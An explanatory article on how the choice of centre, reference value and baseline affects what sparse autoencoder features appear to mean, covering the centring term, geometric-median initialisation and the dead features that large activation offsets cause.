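# How the choice of origin changes what sparse autoencoder features appear to mean

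## What a sparse autoencoder does and where it needs a zero point

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into parts a person can name. SAEs are used in interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what trained networks compute. An SAE's output is the sum of a starting vector, which is the same for every input, and a handful of "features", each with a direction and a strength. One feature might respond to Arabic script, another to bugs in code.

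Every feature strength is measured from some zero point. People choose a zero point when they design and train the SAE, when they delete a feature to see whether it mattered, and when they divide the credit for an output among features. These choices can make the same feature look inactive or constantly active, important or irrelevant.

### Activation vectors and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and passes a list of numbers for each token through a stack of layers. The list for one token at one layer is called an activation vector. Image models work in a similar way on small patches of a picture. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers share one running vector per token, called the residual stream. Each layer takes this vector as input and adds its output back to it. Researchers train SAEs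 on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual layers.

Reading an activation vector one number at a time works badly. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a single neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and making those directions nearly, but not exactly, perpendicular.

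In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) produced the effect in networks small enough to draw. They trained a model to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When many features were present at once, the model kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the model kept four, arranged as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as the points of a pentagon.

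The drawback is interference between features. Levine (2026) works out the pentagon case in *Math for AI safety*. Neighbouring directions are 72° apart, so if features 1 and 2 are both present at strength 1, a measurement along direction 1 returns 1.31, because feature 2 adds 0.31. This is tolerable as long as few features are present together. High-dimensional spaces also have far more room than the pentagon's two dimensions, since the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

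Even if a network stores its features this way, its weights don't come with a list of the directions. A researcher has to infer both a dictionary of directions and the strength of each direction in each activation vector from a large collection of those vectors. Mathematicians call this dictionary learning. An SAE does it approximately, with little compute.

### The equations

The SAE first encodes an activation vector as a list of feature strengths, then decodes the list into an approximate copy of the vector:

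$$z = \sigma\big(W(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i z_i d_i$$

- $x$ is the activation vector and $\hat{x}$ is the SAE's reconstruction of it.
- $b$ is the centre, a vector as long as $x$. The encoder subtracts it and the decoder adds it back. In the first role it goes by the name of pre-encoder bias; for the second, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use the term "centering term".
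- $W$ is the encoder matrix, with one row per feature. Row $i$ measures how strongly $x - b$ matches the pattern for feature $i$.
- $b_{\text{enc}}$ is the encoder bias, one number per feature. The lower it is, the stronger the match has to be before the feature fires.
- $\sigma$ is a threshold function that turns weak matches into exact zeros.
- $z_i$ is the strength of feature $i$, never negative in the standard versions. The full list $z$ is the code.
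- $d_i$ is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that it adds to the reconstruction for each unit of strength.

Bricken and colleagues used this form to describe a layer of 512 neurons with 4,096 features. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (2026) still uses the same pair of equations, with one vector both subtracted and added back. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) fed $x$ into the encoder without subtracting $b$, and kept $b$ only in the decoder. This difference affects what happens when the centre moves.

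Training adjusts all of these quantities together to make a loss small. In the simplest version the loss is

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on feature strength, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A feature at zero adds nothing to the penalty, so training favours codes in which nearly all features are at zero. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstruction still accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

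Three threshold functions are common. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues adopted in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), keeps the $k$ largest numbers in the list and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold, leaves numbers above it unchanged, and sets the rest to zero.

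In a toy example with two dimensions, the centre is (10, 4), feature 1 has the direction (1, 0), and feature 2 has the direction (0, 1). The encoder uses the same two directions, and both of its biases are −1. If the activation vector is (13, 4), subtracting the centre gives (3, 0), and adding the encoder biases gives (2, −1). ReLU turns that into the code (2, 0), and the decoder returns (10, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (12, 4).

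The reconstruction is too small by 1 because the negative encoder bias, which stops features from firing on weak signals, also subtracts 1 from a strength that should be 3. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) proposed JumpReLU SAEs partly for this reason. With no encoder bias and a JumpReLU threshold of 1, the strength stays at 3 and the reconstruction is exact.

### How people give a feature a meaning

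People label a feature after training, based on the inputs on which it fires and on how the network's output changes when somebody removes the feature or turns it up. Bricken and colleagues asked for both kinds of evidence, and for the two to agree.

Templeton and colleagues did this for a feature that they eventually described as errors in code. It fired on a misspelt variable name in Python and on the same bug in C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence, so it did not detect typos in general. It also fired on division by zero and on invalid inputs to functions. These examples show only what activates the feature. To find out what it does, the researchers held its strength at three times its highest observed value while the model processed correct code, and the model produced an error message. When they held it at minus five times that value while the model processed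 faulty code, the model predicted the output that the code would have given without the bug.

Because of the minus sign, the last experiment pushed the activation vector backwards along the feature's direction, which is different from switching the feature off. A ReLU feature never goes below zero by itself, so no code can describe the point where the vector ended up.

For many features, the inputs that activate them and their effects on the output are related but not the same. *From Input to Output* (2026) describes a feature that fires on "cat" and "kitten" and, when amplified, makes "cute" and "lovely" more likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared labels drawn from activating inputs with labels drawn from effects on the output. Each kind of label did better on its own kind of test, often by a wide margin, and combining them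 generally improved both scores. Some features have a clear trigger but little effect. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025), amplifying such features did not meaningfully change the model's text, while features chosen for their effect on the output steered it well.

Good results on both tests also do not establish that an SAE has found the network's own parts. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose directions or encoder were frozen at random values, or whose directions could move only slightly from a random start. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 on automated interpretability, against 0.90 for the fully trained ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour through SAE features, they scored 0.73, against 0.72.

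Both tests also require a zero point. A feature "fires" when its strength is above zero, and the effect of removing it on the output depends on what the researcher puts in its place.

### Four zero points

An afternoon temperature of 12 °C is 12 degrees above freezing, but 3 degrees below normal in a town where afternoons at that time of year average 15 °C. Moving the zero point from freezing to the local average changes the reading from +12 to −3, but it doesn't change the air or the difference in temperature between this afternoon and the next. Unlike a thermometer, an SAE discards values that fall below a threshold, so moving the zero point can also change which values it keeps.

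Discussions of SAEs involve four different zeros, and "zero" or "baseline" can refer to more than one of them. The last column of the table gives values for the toy SAE with ReLU, assuming feature 1 has an average strength of 0.5 over some collection of inputs.

| Zero point | What it is | In the toy example |
|---|---|---|
| Centre | The vector that the SAE returns when every feature is at zero | (10, 4) |
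| Zero strength | The level at which a feature adds nothing to the reconstruction | Feature 1 is at zero whenever the first number is 11 or less |
| Reference value | The value that a researcher puts in place of a feature or component to remove it | For feature 1: 0, 0.5, or its strength on some other input |
| Baseline | The comparison input or code from which an attribution method counts contributions | The code (0, 0), or the average code |

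An activation vector can leave every feature at zero without sitting at the centre. In the toy SAE, the vector (10.8, 4) is 0.8 away from the centre, (10, 4), which is too little to overcome an encoder bias of −1. Both features therefore stay at zero, and the SAE returns (10, 4). Each feature is zero across a whole region of activation space, and the encoder bias and the threshold help determine where that region ends.

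Researchers need the reference value only after training, when they want to know what a feature does. Removing a feature or component is called ablation. *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, a 2018 paper on image-recognition networks, explains that the removed value must stop depending on the input, so the researcher has to hold it constant or replace it in some other way. Three replacements are standard.

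- Zero ablation sets the feature or component to zero.
- Mean ablation sets it to its average over a chosen collection of inputs.
- Resample ablation sets it to the value that it took on another input, which the researcher either draws at random or picks as a counterpart to the first.

"Zero ablation" can refer to two different operations. In the toy example, setting feature 1 to zero moves the reconstruction from (12, 4) to the centre, (10, 4), whereas setting the whole activation vector to zero moves it to (0, 0). The two operations give the same result only if the centre is the zero vector and every feature is off.

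The baseline is used in attribution, a family of methods that divide an output among the inputs or features that led to it. Many of these methods compare the actual input or code with a baseline input or code, and divide up the difference between the two outputs. A feature with the same strength in both codes gets no credit, however strong it is. For example, feature 1, at strength 2, is 2 above a baseline code of zeros, 1.5 above the average code, and 0 above a code that also has it at 2.

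## The centre: what subtracting a vector before encoding changes

The encoder of an SAE subtracts the centre $b$ from the activation vector, and the decoder adds it back. In most designs another parameter can produce the same effect as the subtraction, so the addition matters more. It sets the point to which the decoder adds features to reconstruct each activation vector, and moving that point changes which features the dictionary needs.

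### The encoder bias can absorb the subtraction

Multiplying out the input to the encoder's threshold gives

$$W(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}} = Wx + (b_{\text{enc}} - Wb).$$

The bracket on the right is a list of constants, one per feature, so it acts as an encoder bias. An SAE that subtracts $b$ computes the same code on every input as an SAE that subtracts nothing and has the encoder bias $b_{\text{enc}} - Wb$. The toy SAE from the previous section, with its centre at (10, 4) and encoder biases of −1, would need biases of −11 and −5 without the subtraction. The vector (13, 4) gives (2, −1) before the threshold either way. As long as training can set the encoder bias freely, subtracting a vector doesn't change which encoders are possible.

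Subtracting $b$ before encoding changes where training starts and how it proceeds. Encoder biases often start at zero. In that case, if the encoder subtracts a $b$ that starts near a typical activation vector, each feature initially responds to departures from that vector. If the encoder subtracts nothing, each feature initially responds to the whole activation vector, including any part that all inputs share. During training, a small change to $b$ shifts the reconstruction, and it also shifts every feature's input if the encoder subtracts $b$. Two SAEs that could have reached the same solution may therefore reach different ones.

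The TopK encoder that Gao and colleagues adopted is an exception because it has no encoder bias. It computes $\text{TopK}(W(x - b))$, so each feature's constant term comes only from subtracting $b$. With $b$ fixed, the only way to change that constant is to turn the feature's encoder direction, which also changes what the feature responds to.

For example, let $k = 1$, so the encoder keeps only the largest number, and take the inputs (10, 1) and (10, −1). A horizontal feature has the encoder direction (1, 0) and a vertical feature has (0, 1). Without a subtraction, the horizontal feature has the larger score on both inputs, 10, so they get the same code. Subtracting (10, 0) from each input reduces the horizontal feature's score to 0. The vertical feature scores 1 on the first input and −1 on the second, so it is kept only on the first and the codes differ. An encoder bias of −10 on the horizontal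 feature would have the same effect, but this encoder doesn't have one.

Gao and colleagues found that leaving out the encoder bias did not change the final reconstruction error and slowed training slightly, although they suspected that the learning rate had affected the comparison. Their encoder still subtracted $b$, so this is evidence that a TopK SAE can do without the encoder bias, but not that it can do without the subtraction.

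### How long training takes to find the centre

In *Training SAEs*, a guide for practitioners, Stevens (2025) starts $b$ at zero and advises readers not to worry about subtracting the mean of the data, since the SAE can learn it through $b$. The SAE can indeed learn the mean this way, but doing so takes time, which Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) measured directly in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*.

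They generated artificial activation vectors with a shared offset and varied $\gamma$, the length of the mean vector divided by the length of the vector of standard deviations. At $\gamma = 20$, the part that all inputs share is 20 times as large as the typical variation between them. With $\gamma$ at 5 or below, $b$ covered about 99% of the distance to the mean within roughly 200,000 training steps. After 2 million steps, it had covered only 90% of the distance with $\gamma$ at about 20, and 50–70% with $\gamma$ at 30 or above.

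There were two reasons for this. First, the gradient for an encoder weight is proportional to the input, so a large offset produces large updates to the weights, but the gradient for a bias does not have this factor. Second, a small change in a weight has a large effect when the input is large, so the gap persisted when the researchers switched to an optimiser that changes every parameter by the same amount per step. The features still captured the offset within a few thousand steps, however large it was, but the bias barely moved when the mean had a length of 200 or more.

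The other reason is that some features learn to reproduce the offset, after which little error remains to push $b$ towards it. When every feature was frozen, $b$ covered 99% of the distance to the offset in about 120,000 steps, but it had covered only 87% after a million steps when the features trained alongside it.

The problem can be worse with real activations than with artificial ones. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs on AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, on the protein model ESM3, and on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5. After 100,000 steps, $b$ had captured less than 0.3% of the mean in all three. For the language model GPT-2, $\gamma$ is below 1, so following Stevens's advice should do little harm there. Gao and colleagues, who also worked with GPT models, found that training tolerated a very wide range of learning rates for $b$, possibly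 because they had scaled every input to length 1 and started $b$ near the middle of the data.

Until $b$ reaches the offset, the features have to represent it. This affects how many features are active on every input or on none, as the next section describes.

### Two kinds of input and four centres

No encoder bias can undo a change to the decoder's $b$. If $b$ changes by some vector, the features' total contribution must change by the opposite vector on every input to keep the reconstruction the same.

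Suppose a layer produces only two activation vectors. Inputs of kind A, which make up 90% of the data, produce (10, 1), and inputs of kind B, the other 10%, produce (10, −1). The table gives codes that reconstruct both vectors perfectly from four centres. Every decoder direction has length 1, and the last column is the sum of the feature strengths, averaged over the data.

| Centre | Code for A | Code for B | Average total strength |
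|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1), the geometric median | Empty | "B" feature at 2 | 0.20 |
| (10, −1) | "A" feature at 2 | Empty | 1.80 |
| (10, 0.8), the mean | "A" feature at 0.2 | "B" feature at 1.8 | 0.36 |
| (0, 0) | "A" feature at 10.05 | "B" feature at 10.05 | 10.05 |

With the centre at (10, 1), the SAE reconstructs A with no features, and only B needs one. That feature has direction (0, −1) and could equally be labelled "differs from A". With the centre at (10, −1), the dictionary contains an "A" feature, which fires on 90% of inputs, and no feature for B.

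With the mean as the origin, both features exist and point in opposite directions, so A and B look like opposites. The "A" feature is so weak that a threshold above 0.2 would set it to zero, leaving a small error on nine inputs out of ten. With the zero vector as the origin, each feature represents the whole vector from (0, 0), and most of that vector's length comes from the 10 that A and B have in common. The two decoder directions are therefore almost the same, with a cosine of 0.98 (an angle of about 11°), and a researcher who compared them might conclude that A and B are closely related concepts.

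The network's activations are identical in all four rows. With the first dictionary, A is in the centre, where nobody looks for features. Someone with only that dictionary would find no feature for A and might wrongly infer that the network does not represent it. A feature can be missing from a dictionary, or inactive on an input, because the input is the usual case.

### Why a sparsity penalty favours the median

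Up to a constant factor, the average strengths in the table are also what the sparsity penalty in the training loss charges for. This L1 penalty, as people usually call it, is lowest when the centre is at A, where the average strength is 0.20. For a centre at $(10, t)$, somewhere on the line between the two kinds, the average total strength is

$$0.9(1 - t) + 0.1(1 + t) = 1 - 0.8t,$$

which keeps falling until the centre reaches A at $t = 1$. Each small step towards A shortens the distance for 90% of inputs and lengthens it for 10%.

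Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derived the general version. Suppose that the dictionary is large enough to hold any direction it might need, and that the reconstruction has to be nearly perfect. The cheapest way to get from $b$ to an activation vector $x$ is then a single feature that points straight at $x$, with a strength equal to the distance. Two features pointing in different directions would make a detour, and their strengths would add up to more. The penalty for $x$ is therefore proportional to its distance from $b$, and the best centre is the one with the smallest total distance to the data:

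$$b^* = \arg\min_b \sum_x \|x - b\|.$$

This is the definition of the geometric median, which extends the ordinary median to more than one dimension. The mean instead minimises the sum of squared distances. In the two-kinds example, an SAE with no features would have its lowest average squared error at the mean, 0.36, compared with 0.40 at A.

A stronger penalty moves the optimum from the median towards the mean. Dorrell writes the weight of the penalty as $2\lambda$ and shows that the best strength for an input at distance $r$ from the centre is then $r - \lambda$, or zero if $r$ is smaller than $\lambda$. Each input costs

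$$\ell_\lambda(r) = \begin{cases} r^2 & \text{if } r \le \lambda \\ 2\lambda r - \lambda^2 & \text{if } r > \lambda. \end{cases}$$

Inputs near the centre are penalised by their squared distance from it, as for the mean, and distant inputs by their plain distance, as for the median. For the two kinds of input, the best centre is $(10,\ 1 - \lambda/9)$ for $\lambda$ up to 1.8. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the centre is (10, 0.94), A has an empty code and the "B" feature fires at 1.44. At $\lambda = 1.8$, the centre reaches the mean and the "B" feature also stops firing.

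The centre also determines how many features the dictionary needs. Inputs that lie in the same direction from $b$ can share a feature, so the number of features depends on how many rays from $b$ are needed to cover the data. If the data lie on a line and more than half of them are at one end, the median is at that end and one feature is enough. Otherwise an optimal SAE needs two features with opposite directions.

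For instance, if 40% of inputs lie at (10, 1), 30% at (10, 3) and 30% at (10, −1), the geometric median is (10, 1). One feature points up from it and another points down, and each fires on 30% of inputs. Dorrell also trained a dictionary of 30 features on points arranged in a cross. The geometric median was in the middle of the cross, and only four features were active, one for each arm. With a centre off to one side, the same cross would have needed many more features.

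The derivation assumes the best possible solution, with codes at their ideal values. An ordinary ReLU encoder can produce those codes for data on a line, but not in general, and training isn't guaranteed to find the best centre even where one exists. The argument also depends on the L1 penalty, which a TopK SAE doesn't have. With $k = 1$, all four centres in the table allow a TopK SAE to reconstruct the data perfectly, with a main training loss of zero. Because the loss is the same for all four, the starting value of $b$ may have more influence on the learned dictionary.

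### When the mean and the median come apart

In the two-kinds example, the mean and the geometric median are only 0.2 apart. A few extreme inputs can separate them much further. Suppose one input in a hundred lies at (1010, 1), and the rest are still divided 90 to 10 between A and B. The first coordinate of the mean doubles from 10 to 20, which puts every ordinary input 10 units away from the mean. The geometric median remains at A. It stays meaningful as long as less than half of the data is replaced with arbitrary values.

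Simon and colleagues compared the mean and the geometric median of activations on 19 models and found close agreement on 15. On the other four, two versions of the image model DINOv3 and two of the text model ModernBERT, a small fraction of tokens had extremely long activation vectors, which made the mean 1.7 to 5.5 times as long as the geometric median. On three of the four, these tokens also changed the mean's direction, with cosines between the two vectors of 0.29 to 0.72. Subtracting the mean on these models therefore measures features from a point that resembles hardly any input, and on three of the four it left more features dead at the start of training than no centring did.

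The geometric median has no closed formula, but estimating it takes little compute. Simon and colleagues used Weiszfeld's algorithm on 500 tokens. The algorithm repeatedly averages the points, weighting each by the inverse of its distance from the previous estimate. Using a trimmed mean, which leaves out the most extreme values, or taking the median of each coordinate separately gave essentially the same results on the four models.

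Simon and colleagues' term "mean-centering" can mislead, because their method uses the geometric median by default. They also write that Bricken and colleagues initialised $b$ to the mean of the activations, but the appendix of that work specifies the geometric median.

### How the pre-encoder bias came in, and went out again

Bricken and colleagues added the pre-encoder bias because of a failure on toy problems. When the artificial data had a built-in offset, their autoencoder reproduced a pattern from earlier toy experiments only after they gave it a learned bias at both the input and the output. They used the same vector for both. They acknowledged relying on intuition and anecdote rather than rigorous ablations.

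The same SAEs had a group of features that fired extremely rarely, in one case on about one token in ten million. Almost none had a recognisable meaning. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda found a similar group, containing more than half of the features, in a replication that Bricken and colleagues published with their paper. The features in this group had nearly identical encoder weights, although their decoder directions differed, and on one input 95% of them fired together. The shared encoder direction appeared again when Nanda trained with different random seeds, which suggested to him that it was a real property of the language model.

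The February issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a series of informal research notes, offered a different explanation, in which the pre-encoder bias is central. Some neurons in the layer were only weakly active over the whole dataset. Once the encoder subtracts $b$, such a neuron contributes nearly the same nonzero number on every input. For example, if its activity stays close to 0 and the matching entry of $b$ is 0.2, the encoder receives about −0.2 each time. A weight of 5 on that neuron then adds about −1 to a feature's input whatever the text, which has the same effect as lowering the encoder bias by 1. This hidden bias is the $-Wb$ term in the absorption identity.

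Training therefore reduces a feature's strength both by lowering the encoder bias and by increasing the weights on these quiet neurons. According to Anthropic, nearly all features acquired similar weights on the quiet neurons. Features that represented something useful also had large weights on other neurons. Training weakened the rest each time they fired, until their weights on the other neurons were close to zero and only the shared weights remained, which would make their encoders nearly identical.

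The note attributes the underlying problem to the L1 penalty, which shut features down before they had found a useful direction. The subtraction explains why the failed features looked alike. The note presents this as a potential explanation and says its results should be treated like preliminary results at a lab meeting. If the explanation is right, the direction recurred across seeds because the same neurons are quiet every time, and looking for a concept behind it was a mistake. It would also show the limits of the absorption identity. The subtraction made no new encoder possible, but it gave training a second way to lower a feature's input, which visibly affected the dictionary.

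The April 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* dropped the subtraction, feeding $x$ straight into the encoder and starting both biases at zero. With this recipe, fewer than 1% of features were dead at the end of training, whereas the 2023 setup had often produced many dead or nearly identical features at large sizes. This is weak evidence against the pre-encoder bias, because several things changed together. The team credited most of the improvement to a different change, which let decoder vectors have any length and included that length in the penalty, and they had not tested every decision separately.

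The January 2025 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* gives a recipe that also has no subtraction but recovers much of its effect through the encoder bias. Before training, the recipe runs a sample of data through the encoder and sets each feature's bias so that the feature fires at a fixed rate, 10,000 divided by the number of features. In an SAE with a million features, each one starts out firing on 1% of inputs. Because the bias depends on the feature's actual inputs, it cancels whatever a shared offset adds to them, and the features begin as if the encoder had subtracted a centre. The decoder's $b$ still starts at zero, so the reconstruction lacks the offset until $b$ or the features learn it.

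Gao and colleagues kept the subtraction and, following Bricken and colleagues, started $b$ at the geometric median. Before training, they also averaged the coordinates of each activation vector and subtracted that average from each coordinate, a step that is easy to confuse with centring. For example, the vector (13, 4) has an average of 8.5 and becomes (4.5, −4.5). This step subtracts a different amount from each input and preserves any pattern across coordinates that all inputs share.

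Other work subtracts the dataset's mean. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on an image classifier that recognises types of aircraft. Sharma computed the arithmetic mean of the training activations once and subtracted it during training, evaluation, the search for interpretable features and the ablation experiments. Sharma's stated aim was for features to describe variation around the average pattern instead of an offset common to all images. Using the same mean throughout at least keeps feature strengths comparable between stages.

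Even after subtracting the mean, the SAE's centre can still move, because Sharma's decoder also has a learned bias. When every feature is zero, the SAE returns the mean plus that bias. Since the training loss includes an L1 penalty, Dorrell's result suggests that the bias would tend to move the centre towards the geometric median. The paper doesn't compare this SAE with an uncentred one, so we can't tell from it how much centring affected the aircraft features.

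The recipes differ in what the encoder subtracts and in where the decoder's centre starts:

| Recipe | Encoder subtracts | Decoder's centre starts at |
|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | The decoder's $b$ | Geometric median |
| Anthropic, April 2024 | Nothing | Zero |
| Anthropic, January 2025 | Nothing, but the encoder biases start at values set from data | Zero |
| Gao and colleagues, 2025 | The decoder's $b$ | Geometric median |
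| Stevens, 2025 | The decoder's $b$ | Zero |
| Simon and colleagues, 2026 | The decoder's $b$ | Geometric median by default |
| Sharma, 2026 | The arithmetic mean, fixed | The arithmetic mean plus a learned bias |

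## Silent and always-on features: what centring experiments found

Simon and colleagues trained SAEs with identical settings on two networks. Almost every feature was in use on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, meaning they fired on no input. The difference came from a few coordinates of AlphaFold3's activation vectors, which have large values that are nearly the same on every input. Even before training begins, this offset keeps some features silent and others constantly active, and it continues to do so until the SAE's centre includes it.

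### A constant part and a varying part

Let $w$ be the encoder weights of one feature, and call the number that goes into its threshold its score. At the start of training, with all biases at zero, the score is $w \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation vector, the score splits into two parts:

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu).$$

The term $w \cdot \mu$ is the same for every input, so only $w \cdot (x - \mu)$ depends on the input.

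Suppose one coordinate stays near 1,000 and the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large coordinate adds about 10 to a feature's score on every input. If the feature's weight vector has length 1, the other coordinates typically add or subtract about 1, so the feature fires on every input. A feature with a weight of −0.01 gets about −10 instead and never fires. Only features with almost no weight on the large coordinate can respond to differences between inputs. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ before encoding removes the constant part from every score, so both features would fire on roughly half of the inputs.

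The ratio from the previous section,

$$\gamma = \frac{\|\mu\|}{\|\sigma\|},$$

compares the typical sizes of the two parts. Here $\sigma$ is the list of standard deviations, one for each coordinate.

An offset can silence a feature in two ways. If the constant part is very negative, no input brings the score above zero, so ReLU always returns zero. In a TopK SAE, a feature can also have positive scores and still never fire, because $k$ other features have larger constant parts and take all $k$ places on every input.

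### Predicting how many features start dead

Simon and colleagues derived the share of dead features from $\gamma$ alone. Before training, each feature's weights form a random vector of length 1. In a space with $d$ dimensions, the features' constant parts are roughly normally distributed, with mean zero and standard deviation $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$. The varying part of a typical feature has a standard deviation of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$.

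A feature escapes silence if even one input brings its score above zero. Over $N$ inputs, the largest upward push is about $C$ standard deviations, where $C = \Phi^{-1}(1 - 1/N)$ and $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. With the 100,000 inputs that the researchers used for testing, $C \approx 4.26$. A feature is therefore silent if its constant part is below $-C\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$. Dividing this limit by the standard deviation of the constant parts cancels $d$ and gives

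$$P(\text{never above zero}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

In a TopK SAE, a feature needs more than a positive score. When $\gamma$ is large, the constant parts differ so much between features that nearly the same $k$ features have the highest scores on every input. A feature must then reach a level that only $k$ of the $n$ constant parts exceed. This level is $t_k = \Phi^{-1}(1 - k/n)$ standard deviations above zero, so

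$$P(\text{never in the top } k) \approx \Phi\left(t_k - \frac{C}{\gamma}\right).$$

For an SAE with 8,192 features that keeps 64 per input, $t_k$ is about 2.42, and the formulas give these shares:

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost none | 3% |
| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 20 | 42% | 99% |
| Very large | 50% | 99.2% |

The last column includes the features in the middle one, since a feature that never rises above zero can't fire in a TopK SAE either. The approximation for TopK is close only when $\gamma$ is above about 3, so the 3% in the top row is rough.

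The normal distribution is symmetric, so the middle column also gives the share of features that start above zero on every input. At $\gamma = 8$, a ReLU SAE starts with about 30% of its features silent, 30% constantly active, and 40% whose activity depends on the input. Labelling features by the inputs that activate them would therefore reveal very little about the network for the roughly 60% that are silent or constantly active.

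### How well the prediction holds

Simon and colleagues compared $\gamma$ with the share of dead features at the start of training across 454 combinations of model and layer, from 19 models of text, images, proteins or genomes. With no fitted parameters, the rank correlation (1 means the two orderings match exactly) was 0.82 for features that never rose above zero and 0.89 for features that never reached the top $k$. With artificial activations, the share of dead features rose steadily with $\gamma$, whether the researchers changed the mean or the amount of variation. This is good evidence that the ratio itself matters, rather than merely accompanying some other property of certain models.

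Before computing $\gamma$, the researchers rescaled each token's activation vector to a common length. Doubling a vector's length doubles all its scores without changing their order, so the same features reach the top $k$. But a few very long vectors increase $\sigma$ and make $\gamma$ look small. Without the rescaling, the correlation between $\gamma$ and dead features across the layers of the image model DINOv3-7B was −0.61, opposite in sign to the prediction.

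The formula for features below zero also tends to overestimate the number of dead features in layers where extreme values are common. In one layer of the protein model ESM3, the largest upward push over 100,000 inputs was typically 8 standard deviations, compared with the value of about 4.3 used in the formula. Some features with very negative constant parts therefore fired occasionally, although the formula counted them as dead.

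### Why training revives features slowly

A dead feature contributes nothing to the reconstruction, so the reconstruction error provides no gradient for changing its weights. The feature can start firing only if something else in the SAE changes.

Features that at first never reach the top $k$ recover fairly fast. The features that do fire grow strong while they learn to reproduce the offset, then weaken, which lets others into the top $k$. On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, this recovery happened within about 200,000 training steps, even when Simon and colleagues froze the centre $b$.

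Features stuck below zero recover only if $b$ moves, which takes a long time when the offset is large, for the reasons given in the previous section. When $b$ was frozen, these features stayed dead throughout training.

The fast recovery also creates new dead features. As the strong features weaken, some fall below zero and get stuck there. These losses cancelled about half of the recovery at $\gamma = 20$ and nearly all of it at 30 or above. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, the share of features that never reached the top $k$ fell by 79 percentage points, while the share stuck below zero rose by 76. In the artificial data with $\gamma$ at 30 or above, 75–90% of features were still dead after 2 million steps.

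Recovery time depends on the length of the mean vector as well as on $\gamma$. AlphaFold3 and layer 9 of ESM3 both have a $\gamma$ of about 15, and in both about 98% of features start dead. But the mean vector has a length of about 80,000 in AlphaFold3 and 500 in ESM3. After the same amount of training, 98% of features were still dead on AlphaFold3, compared with 83% on ESM3.

A common remedy for dead features is AuxK, an extra loss from Gao and colleagues that trains them to reconstruct whatever the active features missed. It gives no gradient to features below zero, and it did not make $b$ learn faster. At moderate values of $\gamma$ it still helped, by keeping features from falling below zero. Anthropic's January 2025 recipe instead includes a small penalty that gives inactive features a gradient, which in principle lets a feature below zero recover without waiting for $b$. The team found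 the penalty extremely helpful against dead features, although it had not tested every part of the recipe separately.

### What changes when the centre starts in the right place

If the explanation is correct, starting $b$ at the centre of the data should prevent these deaths. Simon and colleagues found that it did. On ESM3, 83% of features were dead before training without centring and almost none with it. On AlphaFold3, centring reduced the share from 98% to less than 5%. By the end of training on layer 24 of ESM3, about 75% of features were dead with no centring, 25% with AuxK, and almost none with centring. Centring made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, two language models with a low $\gamma$. The explanation predicts this too, which is evidence against centring helping for some unrelated reason.

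Centring on a badly chosen point can be worse than not centring at all, as happened on some of the four models whose arithmetic mean lies far from the geometric median. For each of these four models, the table shows what share of features were dead before training, using the layer where the choice between mean and median mattered most.

| Model | No centring | Arithmetic mean | Geometric median |
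|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3-B | 58% | 92% | 0% |
| DINOv3-7B | 88% | 59% | 2% |
| ModernBERT | 55% | 89% | 0% |
| ModernBERT-Large | 35% | 88% | 0% |

A researcher who tried only the mean might conclude that centring doesn't work on three of these models.

These figures measure activity, but a feature can fire without representing anything recognisable. Simon and colleagues therefore compared the features with 187 biological annotations from the protein database Swiss-Prot. They counted an annotation as captured if some feature predicted it with an F1 score above 0.7, which requires the feature to pick out most of the relevant cases and few others. With 2,048 features, the centred SAE captured 100 annotations and the uncentred one 61. Quadrupling the uncentred dictionary to 8,192 features raised its total only to 73, while a centred dictionary of that size captured 127.

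Part of this advantage probably comes from having more working features. The SAEs in this test kept 16 features per input. In an uncentred SAE with 8,192 features that kept 64 per input, only about 1,400 ever fired, fewer than the 2,048 in the whole centred dictionary. The annotation counts show that centring makes much better use of a dictionary, but they don't show that a typical active feature is easier to interpret.

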